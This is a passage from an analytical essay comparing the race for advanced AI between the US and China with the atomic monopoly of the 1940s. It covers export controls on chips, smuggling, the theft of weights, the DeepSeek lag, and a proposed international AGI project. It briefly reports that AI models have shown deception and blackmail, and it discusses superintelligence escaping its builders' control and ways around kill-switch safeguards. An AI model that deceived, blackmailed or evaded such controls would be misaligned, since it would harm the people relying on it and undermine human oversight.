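The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, calls the entente a delusion. He thinks it goes against American national security interests whatever one's politics or view of China. His argument runs as follows:

1. The entente is a plan to be first to build AI that far surpasses people.
2. Nobody knows how to control such AI, and a race leaves little time to find out.
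3. If its builders can't control it, its power isn't theirs to use. An American superintelligence that ignores Americans is as dangerous to them as a Chinese one.
4. The country that wins the race therefore loses along with everyone else.

If Tegmark is right, the comparison with the atomic monopoly fails. The weapons the United States had in 1945 did nothing until somebody used them, so getting them first was certain to add to its power. The entente strategy assumes that superintelligence will also be under its owner's control. Katzke and Futerman have a similar worry about Aschenbrenner's plan, but they treat loss of control as one risk among several, while Tegmark's argument requires it to be very likely.

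Amodei had replied to such arguments in January. He agrees that AI systems are unpredictable, and lists deception and blackmail among the behaviours researchers have already seen. But he thinks the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power depends on a hidden assumption that it will pursue a single goal with complete consistency. Anthropic's researchers have found that current models are psychologically more complicated, with a range of humanlike personas learned from human writing. So he regards misalignment as a real risk, but doesn't think theory alone shows it to be inevitable or even probable. This evidence is weakened by the fact that it comes from models far less capable than the ones Tegmark has in mind.

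Amodei also replies that if chip controls slow China down for a few years, democracies can use that "buffer" to build AI more carefully and still finish first. In September he estimated that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

By Anthropic's own figures, if China carried on as before, a one-year delay would use up all of a 12-month lead and half of a 24-month one, and a two-year delay would use up even the longer lead. In May the company estimated the lead at several months, which may not cover even a one-year delay. The United States might lose somewhat less of its lead than this, because Chinese developers partly copy American models and would have less to copy. Amodei says that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, but for a delay of this length that is only plausible if China slows down too, whether by agreement or for lack of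 chips.

Whether democracies should race depends on the danger of losing control and on what China would do if they held back. Suppose a democratic government scores a superintelligence that democracies build and control at 1, a world where nobody builds one at 0.8, a superintelligence that an autocracy builds and controls at 0.2, and one that nobody controls at 0. Assume also that the risk of losing control is the same whoever builds it.

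| Risk of losing control | Score from racing | Holding back is better if the chance that China builds it is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | never better |
| 50% | 0.5 | about 43% |
| 90% | 0.1 | about 90% |

The scores are invented, but they show what each man has to assume. If China is certain to go ahead, racing is better at any risk short of 100%, because the democracies would face the same danger either way and racing would give them a chance of controlling the result. So Tegmark has to assume that other countries can be persuaded to hold back, as well as that control is difficult. Amodei has to assume either that the democracies have a good chance of keeping control or that somebody else is nearly certain to build superintelligence if they don't.

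Tegmark says people who want to "race to superintelligence safely" typically argue that it is inevitable, and that their own group had therefore better build it. This fits what Amodei wrote in January, when he called powerful AI probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. It fits his September position less well, since there would be little point in seeking a global slowdown if nothing could affect what China does.

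China's leaders could see a reason for restraint even without trusting the United States, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten their rule too. But they would have to believe in the danger, which is harder while the American companies warning of it continue to build more powerful systems.

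## Keeping a lead with ore, secrets, chips and allies

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (April 1945) that the United States would be much safer if it continued to lead in atomic weapons. The first test was still less than three months away, but he was already buying up the world's uranium to protect the lead. After the war Congress added strict secrecy, which shut out the British as well as the Russians. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want to protect an AI lead in similar ways, with chips taking the place of ore.

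### The attempt to corner uranium

The United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust in June 1944 to buy uranium and thorium, another metal that can be turned into bomb fuel. Groves, who chaired it, wanted to supply the Manhattan Project and to keep ore away from other countries, above all the Soviet Union. Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes his secret survey of where the ore was. His staff went through tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, and gathered information on more than fifty countries. According to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, Groves put $37.5 million into a special account outside the usual audits, and in 1944 alone the Trust bought 3.44 million pounds of ore from the Belgian Congo.

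Groves reported on 3 December 1945 that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of the uranium from countries then producing it. He thought only the Soviet Union, and possibly Sweden, had the ore and the industry to challenge the group in the near future, and he called Soviet ore "far inferior". The State Department later published his letter as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* (1945).

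But the 97% covered only current production. Groves also estimated who held the large low-grade deposits that a country might mine in ten years or more if it ignored the cost. He put the Trust's share of those at 35%, with the rest in the Soviet Union and Argentina. He discounted the Soviet deposits because he thought the Soviets couldn't use them "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", but Stalin was willing to disregard the costs.

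Groves was right that the Soviet Union was short of ore. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) describes decades of disappointing searches, mostly in the Fergana Valley in Central Asia, where the ore was scattered and poor. In 1940 uranium cost ten times as much to extract as any other metal. The secret police took over the mines in 1944 and sent in prisoners from the labour camps, but in spring 1945 the police could count only 430 tons of available ore.

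The Red Army solved much of the problem by occupying places that had uranium. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) describes how Soviet search teams took nearly 340 kilograms of uranium metal from Vienna and found far more uranium in Germany, including over 100 tons of uranium oxide. Groves had assumed that an atomic project needed at least 100 tons. Yuli Khariton, a physicist on the search, later recalled Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, saying that the captured uranium had saved them about a year.

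Soviet troops occupied the old Czechoslovak radium mines at Jáchymov in August 1945. On 23 November the two governments signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the only buyer of Czechoslovak uranium. Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, thinks Soviet officials may have copied it from the Trust's own treaty with Belgium, which their spies had told them about. In his December letter, written ten days after the signing, Groves didn't list Czechoslovakia or Germany among the places that might matter. Nobody yet knew that the richest uranium in Europe lay just across the border in Saxony, in the Soviet occupation zone. East German mines eventually produced about 220,000 tons of uranium.

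The Trust probably gained the United States some time, since Mellor finds that the uranium shortage held up the Soviet bomb in the first years after the war. But by 1948 the Soviets were mining enough for an industrial programme. Uranium was much less rare than Groves believed, and a dictator with forced labour and new territory could get it at a price no company would have paid.

### Chips in late 2026

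The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is now two generations behind its best chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the conditions. Nvidia could ship to China no more than half the number it shipped to American customers for domestic use. US laboratories had to test the chips, and chips that entered the country on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

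On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth of them and related products in three months. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason. The Chinese government had been restricting imports to make its technology companies buy Chinese processors, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. To build up an industry that the United States can't cut off, China turned away chips it could have used. This has no parallel in the 1940s, when Stalin would have taken any uranium the Americans offered.

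Smugglers bring in chips that neither government has approved. American officials think smugglers have brought at least 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips into China, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. In one alleged scheme, sellers sent about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a company in Bangkok. They allegedly used a hair dryer to peel the labels off real Nvidia products, then stuck the labels on dummies to fool inspectors. A co-founder of the server maker Super Micro has pleaded not guilty in a case about diverted chips. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that in October prosecutors charged another Californian with sending $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore.

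A Chinese company can also rent chips that never enter China. Groves didn't have this problem with uranium, because nobody could use it while it was in another country's warehouse. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power wasn't an export, but it reversed this in mid-November 2026, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any datacentre in the world if it knows the datacentre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. That limit is equal to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad, if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. It is too new for anyone to know how well it works,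 and American officials will have to rely largely on datacentres to find out who really owns their customers.

Amodei thinks the United States shouldn't sell the chips to China. In The Adolescence of Technology, he compares doing so to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He is mocking the idea that America wins whenever other countries use its technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had used roughly that argument in January to defend the H200 policy. Nvidia argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

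The comparison overstates the danger of any single sale. One bomb can destroy a city, but a few thousand H200s would add little to what China already has. Chips are more like uranium, because their value depends on how many the buyer gets and what it can do with them. Even Groves let the Soviets buy a few hundred pounds of uranium compounds in 1943, because he feared that a refusal would show them how much the Americans valued it. The chip controls inevitably showed China how much the Americans valued chips. But the large, steady supply that Nvidia wanted to sell would be more dangerous than a single sale.

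Chips are easier to control than ore in one important way, because a country might find uranium in its own territory but would have to build a chip factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes the H200, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The controls therefore only have to cover a handful of firms, whereas Groves had to worry about undiscovered uranium deposits. The drawback is that the supply is concentrated in Taiwan, a dangerous location. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares this to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960.

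He also doubts that the controls can keep China out of the race. In 2024 China could already make 7-nanometre chips, about two generations behind the best, and he thinks those are good enough. Even if they cost China three times as much to manufacture, it could easily afford the extra expense. By Aschenbrenner's figures, making the processor accounts for less than 5% of what Nvidia charges, and Nvidia's chips account for at most 60% of the cost of a datacentre. Manufacturing is then about 3% of the total, and tripling it adds only 6%. If memory and packaging are included, the share of Nvidia's price rises to just under 20%, and tripling the cost adds about 24%.

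This calculation is about the price of chips and doesn't show that China can make enough of them, which Aschenbrenner admits is an open question. The smuggling suggests that China still couldn't make enough in 2026, since few people would risk twenty years in prison to supply chips that buyers could get at home.

### What the atomic spies gave away

At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, guards controlled the gates and censors read the mail. At least two physicists there still gave the design to the Soviet Union, and neither knew the other was spying.

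Klaus Fuchs was a German refugee who had become a British subject and came to Los Alamos in 1944 with a team of British scientists. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier in Santa Fe a description of the plutonium bomb, with a sketch and its main dimensions. Plutonium goes off too early if one piece is fired into another, so the bomb needed a difficult design called implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Theodore Hall, an American who was just turning 19, had passed on the idea of implosion the previous autumn. Two independent sources helped Soviet scientists and police chiefs, who worried the Americans might be feeding them false information. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and went to prison. The FBI questioned Hall but never charged him, because the evidence came from decoded Soviet cables that it wanted to keep secret.

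The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. In 1951 a congressional committee estimated that spies had brought it forward by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in Stalin and the Bomb (1994), estimated one to two years. If he is right, the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years without the spies, who shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

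The Soviets couldn't have saved much more time than that, because they had the design four years before they had a bomb. They spent most of those years finding uranium, building a reactor and using it to make plutonium for the bomb. The reactor didn't start until June 1948.

### Stolen weights and copied answers

Secrecy matters more for AI than it did for the bomb, because someone who steals an AI model's weights skips nearly all the work of building it. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few hard drives.

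Chips still limit what the thief can do. A government that steals a model but has a tenth of the leader's chips can run about a tenth as many copies. The stolen model will also become outdated as the leader trains better ones, unless the thief can use it to develop better models too. Aschenbrenner fears this could happen with a model that can do AI research by itself, and that the thief might then move faster than the United States by taking less care.

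Aschenbrenner also worries about the theft of algorithms, the methods that let developers get more out of the same chips. He thinks better American algorithms could soon be worth as much as a datacentre 10 or even 100 times bigger. Sceptics reply that stolen methods are of little use without tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain only by doing the work. Aschenbrenner thinks Chinese engineers already have that skill, because they train large models themselves, but lack recipes that an insider could explain in an hour on the phone. The Soviets were in a much worse position in 1945, when they had the recipe but had never built a reactor.

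The thefts that have become public are less serious than the ones he fears. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for taking thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and the systems that link them together. This was a real loss, but the engineer didn't take a finished model. But the public cases are weak evidence that model weights are safe, because a company wouldn't notice a spy who copied them well. The Americans didn't identify Fuchs as a spy until after the first Soviet atomic test.

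There is more evidence of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Both claims come from competitors of the accused companies, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for tighter chip controls.

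A rival can distill a model as a customer, without using a spy. But it can't start until the model is on sale, so distillation helps it follow closely behind without giving it the leader's newest model. A company could prevent this by keeping its best models to itself, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next ones. The Manhattan Project didn't face this tradeoff because it never had to sell its product to the public.

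### How Britain lost its share of the bomb

The Quebec Agreement of 1943, Aschenbrenner's model for his alliance, gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb. It also barred each country from telling anyone else about the work without the other's consent. In return, Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. A joint committee in Washington oversaw the work. Roosevelt and Churchill signed another secret agreement in September 1944 to keep cooperating after the defeat of Japan.

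Congress knew nothing about these promises. In 1946 it passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its author, which banned sharing atomic weapons information with any foreign country. McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no ban if he had seen the Quebec Agreement. While Congress was working on the bill, the arrest of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had given secrets to the Soviets, also made it less willing to trust allies.

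The ban came too late to keep the main secrets from the Soviet Union. It hurt Britain, whose scientists remembered a good deal from Los Alamos but could no longer get American data or help. Leaving Britain out from the start would not have kept the bomb secret either, because only one of the spies Fuchs and Hall had come with the British team. Hall was an American, born in New York.

Britain still had some bargaining power because it shared the Trust's ore. By late 1947 American plants needed more uranium, and leading senators had just discovered, to their horror, that Britain could veto the use of American bombs. In January 1948 the British gave up the veto and let the United States have all the Congo's output for two years. In exchange they got information on a limited list of subjects, which didn't include how to build a bomb.

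The British government had secretly decided a year earlier to make its own atomic bomb. It tested one off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress changed the law to allow sharing with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons, and Britain and the United States signed the agreement under which they still cooperate. The American ban had therefore encouraged an ally to duplicate the work at great expense, and the United States resumed sharing only when there was little left to protect.

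### What today's allies would get

An ally reading Aschenbrenner or Amodei might worry that Washington would change its mind again. Aschenbrenner hopes allies would restrain the United States, and Amodei offers them chips, shared defence and part of the economic gains, but neither explains how an ally could prevent such a reversal. Even under the new chip rule, the United States treats some potential partners as risks by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. American companies operating there are exempt if they report regularly.

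Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, has tried to design a stronger guarantee. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that democracies build AGI, and then superintelligence, in one joint project. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners created in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. An earlier study, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), argues that Intelsat is a better guide than the Manhattan Project because AGI's main uses will probably be commercial.

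The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan would be left out at first, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. Members would ban the training of the most advanced models outside the project. They would own it in these shares:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
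| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that follow the rules | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Votes would follow ownership, although companies couldn't vote, so the United States could settle most questions alone. Decisions about what goals to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block one. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that most of the benefit comes from giving allies a say over a few important decisions, and that Washington is more likely to accept this than a project run by committee.

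Britain had nothing like the project's physical safeguards. Half of the datacentres would be outside the United States, and the leader of every founding country would have a switch that could shut the datacentres down. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would be needed to unlock them. Congress could still repudiate the treaty, as it unknowingly did with the Quebec Agreement, but that wouldn't automatically give the United States a working model.

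These safeguards might not hold. A datacentre has to unlock a model's weights to run it, and American police and soldiers would guard the half of the datacentres on American soil. Whoever controlled those buildings might be able to copy the weights while they were in use and disconnect the switches. Forethought proposes splitting the weights only if this is technically feasible. It also accepts that secrets would be harder to keep with more members. If nine governments had access to the switches, foreign spies could look for another Fuchs in any of them.

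Under the proposal, countries outside the project that stop training the most advanced models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, part of its profits and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refuse would lose all AI-related trade with the members. The project would fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it would be far enough ahead to pause when it needed to. That would bring AGI sooner, but the author thinks the ability to stop and start is worth it.

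Forethought argues that the United States has reason to give its allies this much, even though it already leads, because they could help pay for the project, or could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, sell them to China or start their own AGI programme. Allies have more bargaining power here than Britain had with its ore, because the United States could eventually find uranium elsewhere but has no substitute for the Dutch machines. They would lose some of that power if American companies learned to make the equipment, so they would do best to negotiate early. Forethought describes the plan as unfinished and almost certainly wrong in its details, and its author doesn't currently intend to develop it further.

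## How long a lead lasts, from the 1949 Soviet test to DeepSeek

Before the United States had an atomic bomb, American officials were already guessing how long their lead would last. Their guesses ran from three years to twenty, and the ones they relied on most were much too long. AI forecasters have an easier job in one respect, because they can download many Chinese models and test them. But they still have to work out how much a lag of a few months matters.

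### Guesses from three years to twenty

The shortest forecast came from Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and his colleague James Conant. In autumn 1944 they thought the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. That meant 1947 or 1948, a year or two before the actual Soviet test. They concluded that the best hope of avoiding an arms race was to share all scientific information through an international organisation with access to every laboratory and plant.

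Groves expected the Soviets to need twenty years and thought the bomb would give the United States a long-term military and diplomatic advantage. He knew how much industry the work had taken, and Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes how Groves asked American companies whether the Soviets could match it. On 21 May 1945 he called an official at DuPont, the chemical company that had built the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. DuPont had once built an ammonia plant in Moscow, and the official complained that the mechanics there had let the machinery "pound itself to death". The official didn't think the Soviets would live long enough to build another Hanford, even with the blueprints.

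On 1 June four executives gave their opinions to the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials who were working out an atomic policy. Each talked about the kind of plant his own company knew:

- Walter Carpenter of DuPont thought a plant like Hanford would take the Soviets at least four or five years if they already had the basic plans.
- George Bucher of Westinghouse thought they would need at least three years to get an electromagnetic plant, one way of separating out bomb-grade uranium, fully working. With captured German scientists they might have a pilot plant in nine months.
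- James Rafferty of Union Carbide gave them at least ten years for a gas diffusion plant, which separates uranium by passing it through millions of very fine barriers. He thought the barriers alone would take five.
- James White of Tennessee Eastman doubted that they could make precise enough equipment.

The Soviet Union needed only one of these plants to make a bomb, so the shorter estimates should have been given the most weight. Carpenter's estimate was close. Using plans from their spies, the Soviets had a production reactor running three years after he spoke and a bomb 15 months after that.

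Groves heard the same testimony and became more confident in his twenty-year estimate. In June 1948, the month the Soviet production reactor started, he told readers of the Saturday Evening Post that the Soviets couldn't build a bomb in less than a decade even if they had received every American blueprint on the day the war with Japan ended. The drawings for the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, alone would have weighed more than 230 tons.

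Some officials didn't think American policy should depend on exactly when the Soviets would get the bomb. In September 1945, Stimson estimated in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that it would take them between four and twenty years. He thought the timing mattered far less than whether they were willing partners by then. Robert Patterson, who succeeded him that month, wanted to start preventing an arms race at once, since the monopoly would last twenty years at most, as he wrote in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*.

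The CIA made its first forecast in 1946, and its forecasts became less accurate as its analysts studied the question. The dates in the table come from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), except those in the last row, which come from a collection of declassified documents edited by Burr (2009).

| Date of forecast | When the CIA expected the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
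| 15 December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, at the earliest mid-1950 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |
| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The analysts wrote the last forecast three weeks after the test, while other parts of the government were already studying its fallout. In July 1948, an official who trusted the "most probable" date would have planned on another five years of monopoly, but it lasted only 14 more months.

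In October 1949 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the agency had misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic test by only "a few months". He was measuring from mid-1950, the earliest date his analysts had thought possible. Senator McMahon then read out their estimate of mid-1953, which was nearly four years too late.

### How the test came to light

On 3 September 1949, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska with filters designed to catch radioactive dust collected the first evidence of the Soviet test. The Air Force's detection system had already produced 111 alerts, all from natural events such as earthquakes. Its network had been operating routinely only since the spring. If the test had taken place a year earlier, the Americans could well have missed it.

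More planes went up, and the British sent their own to sample the same air as it passed north of Scotland. The Navy checked rainwater from Alaska and Washington. Scientists at Los Alamos and at Tracerlab, a private contractor, analysed the dust independently and agreed that it came from a recent nuclear explosion. The Air Force concluded from these results that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August.

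Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949 but did not say how the government knew about it. Burr thinks the announcement probably stunned Stalin, who didn't know the Americans had a system for detecting nuclear tests. The Soviets had kept the test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own nuclear programme.

The United States sped up its weapons program after the Soviet test. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a rush to build the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than existing atomic bombs. President Truman went ahead anyway in January 1950. In April, officials gave him NSC-68, a secret policy paper that called for a huge increase in military spending to offset the Soviet bomb.

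The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months later, and the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes American shock at the timing. But the Soviet device was a less powerful design, and the Soviets didn't test one comparable to the American type until November 1955. The second American lead therefore lasted either nine months or three years, depending on what counts as catching up, and the same problem comes up when people compare AI models.

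American analysts began to overestimate the Soviets after the 1949 test, having underestimated them before it. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence thought Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the American Northwest. At the end of 1951 the Soviet Union still had only a handful of deliverable bombs.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

The CIA's analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union didn't have enough good uranium ore for a large programme. They had evidence that this was wrong. In January 1947 a source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the entire United States made three to five tons a year. Manufacturers can use calcium that pure to extract uranium metal from ore, and Steury says that so much of it could only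 have had a nuclear use.

By one calculation, the calcium was enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium seemed to point to two plutonium reactors. But such a project would need more ore than they believed the Soviets had, so they trusted the surveys and concluded the programme must be going badly.

The analysts assumed that the Soviets had, at best, a small pilot reactor like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to the Trinity test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit".

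The analysts' timetable worked surprisingly well, although Steury blames them for expecting the Soviets to follow the American path, and Houghton finds the same mistake in Groves's forecast. The Soviets started their pilot reactor in Moscow in December 1946 and tested a bomb 32 months later. The analysts' earliest possible date for a bomb was too late mainly because they had the wrong starting date. The larger error was in their "most probable" date, which allowed several extra years for shortages of ore and equipment.

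The Soviets also had help the Americans hadn't had. They knew a bomb would work, they could read the American government's published account of the Manhattan Project, and they had German specialists as well as spies. As late as 1950, CIA analysts didn't believe the spying had made any difference.

Someone who forecasts Chinese AI by counting chips could make a similar mistake. If China produces a better model than the chip count seems to allow, the forecaster may doubt that the model is that good before checking whether the count is wrong.

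### The release of R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and let anyone download its weights. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. NBC DFW reported that DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% as investors worried that developers would need fewer chips. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

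Much of the shock was about the cost. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO predicts a "bipolar" world with China holding the competitive advantage* was among the reports that linked R1 to a training cost of $6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model underlying R1, released about a month earlier. It covered a single training run of V3 and excluded the research behind the model, any failed attempts and the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

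A week after R1's release, Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which he valued at around $1 billion. He couldn't confirm the number. If it was right, the chips had cost more than 160 times the advertised cost of the model, and DeepSeek had perhaps a third to a half as many as a leading American company.

Amodei also argued that $6 million was roughly the expected cost of training V3. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of four each year, and he judged that V3 was only as good as the leading American models would have been with half the training budget. A model like V3 should then cost about an eighth as much as an American model trained a year earlier. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on its Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $30 million, DeepSeek spent a fifth as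 much, which is no better than the trend.

This depends on Amodei's guess about the trend. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms reduced the cost by a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate V3 should have cost about 30% as much as the American model, so DeepSeek's 20% would have beaten the trend. Amodei's higher figure is plausible, because the older estimate left out improvements in hardware and he thinks progress has since sped up, but he also runs a company that competes with DeepSeek.

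### One power or two

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success made the chip controls more important. When training gets cheaper, he said, companies would rather spend the same money on a smarter model than buy fewer chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to take millions of chips, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

American companies would certainly have that many chips, so the outcome depended on whether China could get them too. If it could, the world would be "bipolar", with two countries holding very powerful AI. Amodei thought China might then take the lead, because it had a large industrial base and could devote more of its talent and money to military uses. If China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. They might be able to make that lead permanent by using their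 AI to build better AI.

He didn't think smuggling would change this, because he thought people could hide $1 billion worth of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Later evidence mostly fits his view. American officials believe smugglers have brought about 115,000 restricted chips into China, which is more than the "few tens of thousands" he had in mind in 2025 but far short of a million.

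His argument is weakest where it assumes that chips divide the world so neatly. A country with a tenth of the United States' chips might still build a model nearly as good some months later and run fewer copies. It would be weaker than the United States but still have very powerful AI.

### What kind of surprise it was

R1 wasn't especially surprising as technology. It roughly matched o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Amodei thinks companies were then spending so little on the new kind of training behind reasoning models that several could catch up cheaply for a while. He regards V3 as the real innovation and puts it level with American models seven to ten months older.

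The cost was more surprising, though partly because people misread the $6 million figure. The biggest change in January 2025 was the increase in public attention. R1 showed users its reasoning, which o1 had hidden. This was also the first time a Chinese company had demonstrated the latest fall in costs before anyone else.

The Soviet test surprised American analysts because of the capability it showed. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until 29 August 1949, and the analysts had thought it would probably not have one for almost four more years. People in Washington cared little about what the bomb had cost. DeepSeek, by contrast, already had good models before R1, which moved it a few months closer to the leaders.

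People had usable evidence before both surprises. The CIA had known about the calcium for more than two years before the Soviet test, and DeepSeek had published V3 and its cost about a month before the market fell.

In some ways Sputnik is the better comparison, because it too alarmed the public more than the technical gap justified. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. But the Soviets reached orbit first, whereas DeepSeek matched something OpenAI had already done.

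### The gap in 2026

The best official measurement of DeepSeek's lag comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government body that evaluates AI models. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's newest model, V4 Pro, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of two months.

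The difference comes partly from the choice of tests. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included two private ones, which developers couldn't easily have prepared for. The table compares V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 74% |
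| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

V4 scores almost as well in mathematics, where both models are close to the maximum score and have little room to differ. It does much worse on the two tests that aren't public and on hacking. If a government cares mostly about cyberattacks, an average across all subjects will understate the American advantage.

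CAISI also combined its tests into one scale, on which every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of completing a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times V4's. If V4 had an even chance of completing a task, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time, which is a large difference for a lag of eight months.

The lag seems to have been fairly steady. In January 2025, Amodei put V3's lag at seven to ten months, although he and CAISI used different methods. R1 had come within four months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, but Amodei predicted that companies would match each other so easily only for a short time, and CAISI's result is consistent with that.

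CAISI found only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, that was comparable to V4 in ability and competitive with it on price. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests.

These comparisons leave out how many copies of a model each country has the chips to run, and they cover only released models. An American company may be using a better one internally, and so may a Chinese company or the Chinese military. In 1949 the Soviets couldn't test a bomb without releasing radioactive dust that a plane could collect, but a developer can train a model in secret without leaving similar evidence. Satellite images can show a large datacentre, but not how good the models inside it are.

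### From months to capability

The size of a gap depends on how fast the leader is improving. If the best American model's score on an index of AI ability rises by 15 points a year, and China follows the same path four months behind, then China trails by a third of a year's progress, or 5 points.

American bomb production worked the same way. By the official count, the United States built four bombs in 1947 and 123 in 1949. A rival following the same schedule four months late would have been about one bomb behind in 1947 and about 41 behind in 1949.

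Now suppose AI starts to do more of the leader's research, so that the leader's pace doubles every four months. The table shows two rivals that both start 5 points behind. One gets the same acceleration four months later, while the other continues at 15 points a year.

| Month | Leader's pace over the previous four months (points a year) | Leader's score | Rival that accelerates four months later | Rival that doesn't accelerate |
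|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 105 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 30 | 115 | 105 | 105 |
| 12 | 60 | 135 | 115 | 110 |
| 16 | 120 | 175 | 135 | 115 |

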